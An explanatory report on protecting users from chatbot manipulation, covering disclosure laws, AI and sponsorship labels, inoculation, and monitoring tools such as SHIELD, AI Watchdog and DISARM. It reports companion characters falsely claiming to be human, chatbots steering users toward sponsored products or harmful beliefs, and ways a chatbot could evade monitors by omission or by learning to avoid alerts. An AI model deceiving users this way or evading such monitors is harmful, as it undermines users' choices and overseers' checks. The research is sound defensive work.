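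Washington's governor signed another law, HB 2225, in 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and aim to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) warns in *A view from DC* that this could include an ordinary customer service bot if the company uses it to build brand loyalty. The law requires notices, restricts manipulative techniques aimed at minors, and lets users sue.

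### Reminders for people who already know

Most companion users already know that the chatbot isn't a person. Data & Society, a US research institute, spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, therapists, developers and others about emotional support. Oduro, the institute's policy manager, reports in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (2026) that participants were not confused about what they were talking to and found comfort in it anyway. She concludes that notices telling users they are talking to an AI aren't the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm.

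The New York lawmaker Alex Bores accepts her starting point. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he says people know a chatbot is an AI but start treating it like a human and developing feelings for it. He thinks regular interruptions disrupt that process.

Oduro's interviews show that people already know the facts, but this doesn't refute Bores, because his claim is about how the notice's interruption affects their feelings. To test his claim, researchers could randomly assign regular companion users to see the reminders or not, then compare their loneliness, attachment and hours of use some weeks later. Neither Bores nor Oduro cites such a trial.

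Without one, it is hard to say whether the reminders do more good than harm. Oduro's participants described turning to chatbots when they were alone, to talk about shame or grief they felt unable to share elsewhere. Being told at that moment that nobody is there might prompt someone to phone a friend, or it might make them feel lonelier. Timing and wording probably matter a great deal, and a reminder on a three-hour timer appears regardless of what the person has just confided.

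People stop reacting to warnings they have seen many times, an effect the European Commission calls "banner blindness" and warns providers about. Research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggests that people keep reacting for longer if the warning's appearance varies, but a user would still be reading much the same sentence for months.

Some companion characters also contradict the notice. In *The Ticker Tape*, a post for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, Phillips describes asking characters on several apps in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Character.ai said it was. A character on Kindroid claimed to have been "born human", and one on Nomi said it was "definitely" human. A character on Nastia described itself as "fully flesh and blood", then asked what had made the user wonder and whether they had been talking to "some sketchy characters lately".

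Other systems answered truthfully. Pi said it was an AI, and a different character on Nastia said it was "not quite human", so truthful answers are technically possible even within one app.

One researcher chose these few exchanges, so they don't show how often such claims occur. The quotations also leave out any labels that were on the screen. Some of the exchanges were obviously role play, such as one in which another Character.ai character claimed to be human while playing Oscar Wilde, which few adults would believe. But the Nastia reply is harder to excuse as fiction, because it answers a sincere question and then casts doubt on the person's reasons for asking.

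In the EU, answers like these would appear to conflict with the Commission's guidelines, which call for disclosure whenever someone asks. Phillips works in England, where the AI Act doesn't apply. New York's section requires a notice but doesn't cover how the companion must answer questions, so a company could show the notice on time and its character could contradict it a minute later.

### Labels on persuasive text

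Labels can identify AI-generated text as well as chatbots. Article 50 requires a label when a business publishes such text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it.

Early studies gave mixed results on whether labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which readers found arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. In another, readers thought a source labeled as AI was less competent, but they were just as willing to use and share its advice. A third line of work found that the label made little difference when the message matched the reader's personality.

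Gallegos and colleagues ran a larger test in July 2024. They had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected any factual errors. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

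The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet their support rose by about as much as everyone else's. Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even a 1.73-point reduction, the most favourable result in that interval, would have removed only about 18% of the average shift.

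Older participants were a partial exception, responding about three points less to a message labeled as written by an AI than to one labeled as written by a human. Gallegos and colleagues found no such difference by party, education, prior knowledge of the policy or experience with AI.

This result is not purely a failure. The messages were accurate and supported by evidence, so readers had little reason to discount them because of who wrote them. Someone who rejected a sound argument on seeing "AI" would have resisted persuasion but shown poor discernment. The labels also described the supposed author as an expert, which may have offset any suspicion. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how a label would affect people's responses to a misleading message. It is evidence against the idea that the word "AI" makes people read more critically, since those who saw it were no more likely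 to judge the message inaccurate or to hesitate before sharing it.

### Advertisements inside the answer

A "sponsored" label should work better than an identity label, because it tells people that somebody has paid to influence them. The question became pressing in 2026, when ChatGPT began carrying advertisements. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that major companies had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

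Search advertising provides an established model for such labels. The US Federal Trade Commission expects search engines to mark paid results with a word such as "ad" and to set them apart with shading or a border, and Ambrose wants a similar requirement for chatbots. This approach suits an advertisement in its own box, which people can scroll past or remove with software, although Salvi and colleagues note that many users struggle to identify advertisements even then. A chatbot that gives advice also chooses which products to mention and how favorably to describe them, so a border around one product doesn't show that the chatbot undersold the others.

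Salvi and colleagues tested this with 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each participant browsed a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, and chose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
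|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(Accuracy here is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.)

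Putting sponsored books first had little effect on people's choices, but when the chatbot also argued for those books, the share of people choosing one more than doubled. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Most of those who did notice could identify the books it favored, so people's main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

The labels and the warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Measured from the 20% that random choice would give, the estimated protection is

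$$1 - \frac{55.5 - 20}{61.2 - 20} \approx 0.14.$$

In other words, the best estimate is that full disclosure removed about a seventh of the steering, and the true figure could be zero.

Many participants don't seem to have taken in the labels. After choosing a book, they could keep it or swap it for a dollar, and the researchers offered them the same choice again after explaining the experiment. In each group whose chatbot promoted books, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points after the explanation. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, even though they should already have known about the sponsorship.

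However, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest on average, and readers risked little by accepting a recommendation. A person might reasonably see the label and take the book anyway. Marta's hotel cost €35 a night more than the alternative and had worse reviews, so a label might have led her to check the price. The experiment doesn't show whether people pay more attention to a label when the sponsored product is a bad deal.

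The chatbot with visible labels sold more sponsored books than the one that tried to hide its purpose, 55.5% against 40.7%. Concealment made the promotion harder to spot but also weaker. A company in this position would earn more by disclosing its sponsorship and promoting as hard as it liked, which suggests why companies might accept a labelling rule without much protest.

A labelling rule would also not cover every kind of steering. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) points out that a model could favour some products simply because its training data contained more about them. Nobody has paid for that preference, so there is no sponsor to disclose.

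### Inoculation

Labels give people a fact about an AI system but leave them to work out what it means. Inoculation, also called prebunking, teaches people the signs of manipulation. It is named after vaccination because exposure to a weakened form of manipulation is supposed to prepare people for the real thing.

1. The lesson opens with a warning that an assistant may try to steer its users, so that people have a reason to pay attention.
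2. Learners see a mild and rather clumsy example, such as a mock chat with three gushing sentences about one hotel and a bare mention of another.
3. An explanation follows. The adjectives have taken the place of prices and ratings, and asking for both would expose the gap.
4. Learners practise, either by spotting the tactic in new chats or by writing a slanted recommendation themselves.
5. Days or weeks later, they meet the tactic in a real conversation and, if the training has worked, recognise it.

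Training can take the form of a game, such as *Bad News*, in which players act as someone who produces misinformation. After playing, they rated tweets that used common misinformation techniques as less reliable than they had before.

The evidence is better for inoculation than for labels. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved people's discernment without making them distrust everything.

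Learning to recognise manipulation does not necessarily help people judge whether a claim is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 7,286 participants that tested inoculation against emotional manipulation. The training made people better at identifying manipulative content, but they became better at telling true claims from false ones only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether a claim is true.

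This makes sense, because a message's emotional tone doesn't show whether it is accurate. For example, someone who brings up recent plane crashes to keep a friend from flying is using real events. Inoculation training helps the friend notice the appeal to fear, but to decide whether to fly, the friend needs to know how often planes crash. People therefore need a separate prompt to judge whether a message is accurate.

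The effect also fades. In experiments published in 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the benefit of playing *Bad News* lasted at least three months among players who were tested repeatedly. Among players who weren't tested in between, it had shrunk within two months and was no longer statistically significant. The repeated tests probably served as practice, so a single lesson when someone opens an account would need refreshers.

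Most of this research used posts, headlines and other fixed material, which people can examine at their own pace. In a conversation, manipulative messages are mixed in with helpful ones, and the person has to keep responding. The few results from conversations are discouraging. In the trial of AI Watchdog, a tool that monitors chats, briefing people on dark patterns beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance. Shoppers in the labelled condition of the book experiment also received a warning, but no examples or practice.

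Inoculation also may not transfer to chatbots because it teaches people to spot tactics, and experiments by Sabour and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that tactics may not be what gives a chatbot its influence. If a chatbot steers people mainly by leaving out information, training them to ask for the price or the alternatives may work better than training them to detect flattery.

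### AI literacy duties

Broader education would cover how these systems work, where they fail and who profits from them. The EU's AI Act originally required companies that provide or deploy AI to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble gives the cost to smaller businesses as a reason for the change.

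Even the stricter version did little for the public, because it covered employees and others who operate AI on a company's behalf. Under either wording, the travel company would have to consider training the people who run its assistant, but Marta would get nothing. The amended article also asks the Commission and national governments to support companies' efforts, but that support is again for training staff.

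Schools and public campaigns could fill the gap. Ambrose recommends teaching children to identify reliable sources, recognise how unhealthy attachments to technology develop, and understand that AI systems don't have emotions. She adds that children generally can't fully understand long-term consequences until about 15 or 16, and wants parental controls until then.

Adults seem unlikely to pick up the same skills just by using chatbots, since the experienced chatbot users in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues were more willing than others to follow a chatbot's advice.

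### The dispute over transparency

Ambrose and Oduro agree more than their employers' positions would suggest. Both think notices that a chatbot isn't human are largely ineffective, but they disagree about what should come next. Ambrose compares the notices to cookie banners, which most people click through without reading, and thinks they let companies and legislators show concern without protecting anyone.

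Ambrose favours disclosure where it is useful, especially about paid content, along with education and parental controls. She argues that bans and content restrictions would cut young people off from tools that may help them, including when no trusted adult is available. She also argues that rules against flattery are hard to define and that users want different things from a chatbot. In her view, transparency leaves the decision with the family.

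Oduro thinks that leaves too much to the user. People of any age may understand what a chatbot is and still become dependent on it. She proposes disclosures about a system's limitations, the mental health risks and the signs of dependence, and wants them to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges. She would combine these with limits on the designs that create dependence.

The book experiment is a problem for Ambrose's recommendation, because it tested that kind of disclosure and found little benefit. Her cookie-banner comparison could apply to "sponsored" labels as easily as to "not human" ones. Oduro's richer disclosures may well work better, because they would tell many users something new. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, disclosures that described manipulative tactics greatly reduced how far participants moved toward a chatbot's hidden aim. But a company that wants to show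 a message during an emotionally heavy exchange has to monitor conversations to detect one, and so loses the main practical advantage of a general notice.

Paid-content labels are still worth requiring, for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Once a company must disclose sponsorship, an undisclosed payment is a violation that regulators can look for in the company's contracts. A label also lets the minority of users who care about sponsorship choose another assistant. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that AI labels may help people decide what to read, even if the labels don't change how people respond to it.

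A label might also do more if people could act on it at once. Graziosi and Passarella, in *Design Transparency Labels*, propose notices that name a persuasive feature while it is operating and offer a way to turn it off. Their example for YouTube tells viewers how many videos have played automatically in a row, next to a switch that disables autoplay. A companion app could show a similar label when a character answers a goodbye with "one more thing". Graziosi and Passarella haven't tested the labels on users, and they rely on companies to build them voluntarily in the hope of earning trust. A company would have to believe that this trust was worth more than the extra time users spend with the feature on.

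## Tools that watch a conversation and warn the user

A monitoring tool checks each answer as it arrives and alerts the user only if something seems wrong, whereas a label looks the same on honest and slanted answers. The tool would show nothing while Marta's travel assistant described neighbourhoods, then display a just-in-time warning next to the lopsided hotel descriptions.

Most of these tools work in roughly the same way.

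1. The user sends a message and the chatbot answers.
2. The tool passes the exchange to a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. This is usually a second language model with written definitions of the tactics it should look for.
3. The classifier returns either the name of a tactic, such as brand bias, or a code for "nothing found".
4. If there is a match, the tool shows an alert, perhaps with the suspicious words highlighted or a question for the user to consider.
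5. The user decides what to do. The chatbot's answer stays on the screen.

The classifier is separate from the chatbot because a chatbot that slants its answers can't be relied on to evaluate them, and its provider may profit from the slant. The drawback is that another program, and possibly another company, reads everything the user writes.

### From web pages to companion chatbots

The idea comes from browser extensions that look for dark patterns on web pages. *From Awareness to Action* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Dark Pita, a Chrome extension that recognises 13 dark patterns on Amazon, YouTube, Netflix, Facebook and Twitter. On Amazon, for example, it highlights the prominent "Buy Now" button and explains how the button encourages impulse purchases. Users can have Dark Pita recolour the button to match "Add to Cart", or show an alert whenever the pointer reaches it.

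Fifteen people used Dark Pita for two weeks and switched on changes like these 280 times. Some began noticing similar designs on sites the tool didn't cover. Several trusted it more than the platforms' own settings because it came from a third party. Their preferences also varied with what they were doing. Three liked YouTube's automatic previews on the home page but turned them off while watching a video. Lu and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone spent less time or money, and some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

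Dark Pita uses handwritten rules that match pieces of a page's code to find dark patterns. Two of its changes broke during the study because Amazon and Netflix updated their sites. Such rules can't catch a chatbot's flattery because it is worded differently every time, so a conversation monitor needs a classifier that can interpret text.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, a monitor for companion chatbots. SHIELD is a set of instructions that turns an existing language model into a classifier. It checks for five harmful chatbot behaviors: fostering excessive attachment, crossing boundaries, role-playing abuse or crime, manipulating people into staying, and encouraging them to withdraw from others.

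The researchers gave five chatbots 100 invented prompts, and one researcher, who had experience as a psychotherapist, judged the replies. SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies (59%) and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 acceptable ones (5%), so about 63% of its alerts were correct. The paper describes this as a 50–79% reduction in inappropriate content, depending on the chatbot, but that counts every flagged reply as if the warning had removed it. No users took part, so the test can't show whether people would heed the warnings.

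SHIELD caught 59% of the inappropriate replies when its instructions defined each problem in detail, but only 30% when they just named the problems. Llama Guard 4, a model made for screening unsafe content, caught none. A company's existing safety filter may therefore do nothing about emotional manipulation.

Each test conversation also consisted of only one prompt and one reply. An AI companion that discourages someone from seeing friends may do it over months, through remarks that each look harmless.

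### AI Watchdog

In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a monitor called AI Watchdog on people during live conversations. It appears beside the chat as an animated dog, which sits and watches until its classifier finds a dark pattern, then barks. The user also sees a message with the name of the suspected pattern and a question about the exchange. The researchers chose a dog because it suggests vigilance without authority, and because a humanlike adviser would have been a dark pattern by their definition.

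The classifier looks for sycophancy, brand bias, sneaking, harmful generation and anthropomorphism, which are all the *DarkBench* categories except user retention. It runs on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run independently. The researchers picked it from nine candidates because it agreed with their script on 92% of 90 test replies. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%, and most errors were false alarms.

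The experiment had 150 participants, and the researchers registered their predictions beforehand. Each participant used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation on social media. Ten of GPT-4o's 28 replies followed instructions to use a dark pattern, and each of these led to a choice. Marta's example is based on one of those choices, the choice of hotel. Participants could also click a small flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

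| Condition (30 people each) | Steered options taken | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. It cut compliance by 18 percentage points, and the data suggest a true effect between about 8 and 28 points. In the hotel choice, half of the unprotected participants picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning.

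The two briefings, a form of inoculation, lowered compliance by about 12 points. This result was not statistically significant, but groups of 30 are too small to rule out a useful benefit.

Lower compliance isn't always an improvement. The hotel choice had a fairly clear wrong answer, but for eight of the ten manipulative replies, participants accepted or declined a suggestion. A suggestion that follows a compliment on someone's taste might still be a good one. The paper reports compliance only for the steered choices, so readers can't calculate discernment.

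In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier caught an average of 8.7 of the ten scripted dark patterns and flagged 4.1 other replies. Nearly a third of the warnings were therefore about replies that weren't supposed to contain a dark pattern, and human coders found one in only 2% of such replies. People may have learned to look more closely at the slanted messages, or getting about 13 warnings may have made them warier of everything. A comparison group that received warnings at random would have helped to separate these explanations.

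The test also made detection easier than it would be in real use, where a commercial assistant wouldn't write its sales pitch to match the classifier's instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o to describe one hotel in two or three warm sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence. The classifier's instructions were to look for several sentences about one option and one sentence about the other.

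### Making people stop and think

The researchers had predicted that the warning requiring a written reply, a form of cognitive forcing, would work best. Earlier studies of single decisions gave grounds for this prediction, because making people commit to their own judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation had reduced overreliance more reliably than explaining the recommendation did.

The prediction failed. Compliance was 63.0% in the group required to write a reply, not significantly different from either the unprotected group or the group with dismissable warnings. Requiring the reply therefore had no detectable benefit, but the result doesn't establish that it made the warning worse.

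Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply took attention people needed to examine the message, or led them to think of reasons to accept the recommendation, but they tested neither explanation. A simpler explanation is that the task became annoying. The average participant in this group would have had to write about 13 replies, several of them about harmless messages, and the tool accepted any text.

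Cognitive forcing also failed in a study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three versions of it did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. But they also describe security software that briefly blocked a risky action and made people two to three times more likely to decide with the relevant information. Forced pauses probably work better before an occasional risky step, such as a payment, than at every suspicious sentence in a long chat.

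### Resisting without noticing

The dismissable warning changed people's choices but did not make them better at flagging manipulation. People given the warning flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, about the same share as people with no protection, and the two groups later gave similar ratings of how much manipulation there had been. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

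The flagging rates probably understate how often people in the groups with live warnings recognized manipulation, since someone who has just been warned about a message has little reason to flag it as well. But that wouldn't explain why their ratings at the end were no higher either. A person can hesitate over a recommendation and choose something else without concluding that the assistant was manipulating them.

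Participants flagged an AI's claims of human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread in a bakery, more than any other pattern, but still followed the accompanying suggestion 73% of the time. This may have been reasonable, since the bakery could be good even if the memory was made up.

A tool can therefore protect people without teaching them anything they could use once it is gone. Nobody has tested whether people who use AI Watchdog make better choices the next day, when they no longer have it.

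### DISARM

AI Watchdog warns people that a message may be manipulative but doesn't tell them what the chatbot is trying to achieve. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tested DISARM, an interface that also gives the chatbot's motive. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupts the conversation to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. Users then choose how much detail to see.

- A small tag under a reply says whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social.
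- Clicking the reply highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic and explains how it may work on the reader.
- The same view describes the hidden incentive that the tactic may serve.
- A running summary, laid out like a nutrition label, shows the share of replies that used a tactic and what a healthier assistant would have done.

An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. The researchers interviewed 12 people who tried it and found that hardly anyone used the panel, because there was too much in it. They replaced it with the summary, which stays folded in a corner until someone opens it.

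In the main experiment, 488 Americans each discussed a question, such as whether to trust companies with personal data, with a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot was instructed to move them toward a harmful belief. About half of the participants had DISARM, which reduced the average shift toward that belief by 12 points out of 100, the 78% protection calculated earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, adjusted for topic, is about 8 to 16 points.

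Participants in both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers. DISARM kept people closer to their original beliefs without making them less sure, which could be good or bad depending on whether those beliefs were right.

Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to choose at most one tactic and one hidden incentive, and DISARM showed these choices to the user as tags, without any live detection. Smith and colleagues call this an oracle design, and they used it so that a detector's mistakes wouldn't obscure the effect of the disclosures. No outside tool would have such access to a commercial chatbot.

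The researchers had first tried a classifier. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The coders in the AI Watchdog study reached 0.77 or higher, probably because they were looking for five rather blatant patterns instead of 17 subtler tactics. The 78% is therefore the effect of near-perfect information, which no tool can yet supply.

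The disclosures may not explain the whole effect. The chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so DISARM may have worked partly by prompting people to object, which made the chatbot ease up. A commercial system might press harder instead. People who had just read that a chatbot was manipulative might also have wanted to appear unmoved when they rated their beliefs again.

The opening notice alone may account for some of the effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people, in which a general warning before a conversation about politics gave some protection. Smith and colleagues tested their notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't tell which parts mattered.

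### How people answered back

DISARM didn't suggest how to reply to a manipulative chatbot. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM's users into 16 kinds of response to see how they replied.

| What the user did | Kinds of response | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Went along | Ordinary replies; very short replies | 40.5% |
| Disputed the advice | Questioning its logic; saying it didn't fit their situation or values; giving a counterexample; asking for evidence | 28.4% |
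| Redirected the chatbot | Asking for specifics; refusing a suggestion; asking for the other side; telling it to drop an argument | 24.0% |
| Reacted emotionally | Disbelief; discomfort; hostility | 7.0% |
| Confronted its motives | Pointing out a pattern of bias; asking if it was manipulating them; ordering it to stop | 4.6% |

(Some messages fall into more than one group.)

Users disputed the advice about six times as often as they confronted the chatbot's motives, even though DISARM had told them what those motives were. The study didn't test why, but one likely reason is that they still wanted help with their question. Asking which funds to buy, or pointing out that a suggestion is too expensive, could get them a better answer. Accusing the chatbot of manipulation would mostly lead to a denial, and they already knew its hidden aim. They also had to send at least seven messages, so they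 couldn't leave right away, as many people might after learning that a chatbot was working against them.

The 40.5% is the share of messages, not people, that went along. It overstates how passive users were after the warning, because the average person sent about eight messages and the first three came before the warning appeared. The researchers also didn't classify the messages of people without DISARM, so it isn't clear how much the disclosures changed the way people argued.

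People who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further toward its aim (a correlation of 0.28). Those who disputed the advice or expressed disbelief tended to move less. Arguing may protect people, but people who were already hard to persuade may also argue more.

Smith and colleagues suggest giving users ready-made requests, such as one for evidence or an opposing view, and a clear way to leave. They worry that without these, people who feel protected by a warning tool could keep talking to a harmful system. They also want the chatbot to change its behavior when a user objects, because users shouldn't have to keep resisting the same system.

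### Why the two results can't be compared

DISARM's 78% can't be compared directly with AI Watchdog's 18 points, because the 78% is a proportion of a shift in belief and the 18 points are a difference in how often people made certain choices.

AI Watchdog doesn't show what proportion of the steering the warning removed. No group used an honest assistant, so we don't know how often people would have picked the same options without being steered. If they never would have, the warning removed 18 of 71.7 points of steering, or 25%. If they would have picked them half the time anyway, it removed 18 of 21.7 points, or 83%.

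The test conditions also differed. AI Watchdog's users talked to a mostly helpful assistant that occasionally used a dark pattern, and many of the warnings they saw were false. DISARM's users talked to a chatbot that pushed one harmful belief throughout the conversation, and they got accurate information about how it did so. DISARM also revealed the chatbot's hidden aim, which gave users a reason to discount everything that served that aim. To find out which design is better, researchers would have to test both with the same classifier and the same assistant, and include an honest assistant for comparison.

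### False alarms

A tool's warnings may be mostly correct in an experiment but mostly false alarms in ordinary use, even if the classifier is equally good in both.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. (These numbers are invented, although the 5% matches SHIELD.) Marta uses it while planning her trip, and 2 of the assistant's 20 messages are manipulative. Later she switches to a more honest assistant, and only 2 of its 400 messages are manipulative.

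| | 2 in 20 | 2 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts expected | 80% of 2 = 1.6 | 80% of 2 = 1.6 |
| False alarms expected | 5% of 18 = 0.9 | 5% of 398 = 19.9 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 1.6 / 2.5 = 64% | 1.6 / 21.5 ≈ 7% |

The detector is no worse in the second case, but it has far more honest messages to be wrong about. In general, if $b$ is the share of messages that are manipulative, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, then

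$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

When manipulation is rare, catching more of it hardly improves the reliability of a detector's warnings. In Marta's second case, even if a detector caught every manipulative message, only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. Getting back to 64% would require reducing false alarms from one in 20 honest messages to about one in 440.

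AI Watchdog did worse than the invented detector on this measure. It flagged about 23% of the replies that weren't scripted to contain a dark pattern. If 2 of every 400 messages were manipulative, about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

How rare manipulation is depends on the definition and the app. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a belief in persecution, in fewer than one in a thousand. This isn't the same as manipulation, and they counted conversations rather than messages. But if a detector with the invented error rates judged whole conversations and one in a thousand was bad, under 2% of its alerts would be correct.

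Sharma and colleagues found higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Manipulation can also cluster at particular moments. De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps and found that 37% of goodbyes received a manipulative reply. At that rate, about 90% of the hypothetical detector's alerts would be correct. A tool that checked only goodbyes or product recommendations would miss some manipulation, but people would have a reason to take its alerts seriously.

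### Fatigue and distrust

With 20 false alarms for every one or two real ones, Marta would soon stop reading the alerts. Bad timing can have the same effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings that interrupted a task, because the warning and the task competed for attention, but disregarded far fewer when the same warnings came at a quieter moment. Some people who tried the early version of DISARM complained that its first notice appeared before they had finished reading the message it was about, so the researchers delayed it.

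Users who keep believing the alerts may come to distrust good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a study of live fact-checking in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information. A false alarm about a chatbot's correct advice to see a doctor could do more harm than a compliment the tool failed to flag.

DISARM gives some evidence on whether distrust spreads to other systems. Participants rated whether AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind, once before the experiment and again after learning its purpose. The average rating on a seven-point scale fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who had seen the disclosures, and hardly changed among the rest. Both groups became more sceptical by similar amounts on three other measures of trust. The spillover was small, but it came from a single conversation of about eight messages. People who saw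 such disclosures every day might lose much more trust, perhaps with good reason if the disclosures were accurate.

Users may also not want the warnings. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Someone who enjoys having a chatbot confirm their theory is likely to see a warning as an error and turn the tool off.

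### Who reads the conversation

A monitor has to read every message to find the few that call for a warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue that the classifier should run on the user's device, and chose an open-weight model to make this possible. But their prototype sent conversations to a server run by the researchers, because many participants' computers weren't powerful enough to run the model. A smaller classifier could run locally but might make more mistakes.

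An ordinary user can't easily tell an honest monitor from a tool that collects conversations for other purposes, since both need permission to read the chat. Koi, a cybersecurity company, reported that eight browser extensions with over 8 million users in total were harvesting people's conversations with AI systems. All but one carried a "Featured" badge from the Chrome or Edge store. The most popular, Urban VPN Proxy, listed AI protection among its security features, according to TechSpot, and switching off its other functions didn't stop the collection. The Star's *Cybersecurity experts warn that this browser extension is selling your chats* (2025) describes the allegation that the extensions logged and sold conversations.

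The chatbot's own provider already has the conversation, so a monitor run by the provider would add less privacy risk. It could also see the chatbot's instructions, which would help it detect hidden aims. But a company that earns commissions from a hotel chain has little reason to warn users about its chatbot's hotel recommendations. Ben-Zion and colleagues expect many AI companion companies to resist a tool like SHIELD because those companies profit from keeping people engaged. SHIELD also delays each reply, which gives even a willing company a reason to leave it out.

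Whoever runs the monitor also gains influence over its users. AI Watchdog changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could use the same method to steer people. For example, a monitor could promote one company's hotels by warning users only about a competitor's. A monitor's records could also show which users are easiest to influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent auditors to examine monitors as well as chatbots.

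An auditor would also have to consider how the monitor defines manipulation. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that the people who defined SHIELD's five problems were mostly European men trained in psychiatry and neuroscience, and that there is no general agreement on proper boundaries with a companion chatbot. Users may disagree about whether a chatbot's declaration of love is manipulative, because some may have downloaded the app to hear one. Dark Pita let people choose which patterns to change, and a conversation monitor could let them choose which patterns to flag.

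### Chatbots that adapt

Users can check how an openly available classifier protects them, but a chatbot company can also test its messages against it. The company could generate several versions of a sales pitch and send one that sets off no alert. Ben-Zion and colleagues kept their test prompts out of their public files so that future models wouldn't learn from them, but a company could write its own prompts.

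A chatbot could also learn to avoid alerts without anyone intending it. If people rate answers lower when a warning appears, training on those ratings will favour answers that trigger no warning. Some of those answers will be honest, but others will be slanted in ways the classifier misses. Williams and colleagues similarly found that training on simulated users' ratings produced manipulation that standard safety tests often failed to catch.

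Leaving things out is probably the easiest way to evade a classifier. Marta's assistant could describe both hotels in the same even tone and not mention that the guesthouse is cheaper and has better reviews. Nothing in the wording would match a tactic, but the omission could still steer her. A monitor could catch it only by looking up the hotels and comparing them itself. Such a monitor would be harder to build than a classifier of tactics, but an assistant couldn't evade it by changing its wording.

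## Settings that limit engagement, memory and time

Settings can limit what an AI system remembers, how it talks and how it ends a conversation. They act before a manipulative message appears, while a warning tool has to catch each message as it appears and will miss some. For example, if Marta turns off her travel assistant's memory, it can't use her dislike of street noise to sell her a hotel next year.

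How well a setting works depends partly on what it controls. A streak, which rewards people for opening an app on consecutive days, is ordinary code, so a company can remove it completely for anyone who doesn't want it. It can remove a list of remembered facts just as completely. Flattery is harder to remove because it is a tendency the model acquired in training, not the product of any single part of the software. A "less flattering" setting probably works by adding an instruction that the model may follow only loosely.

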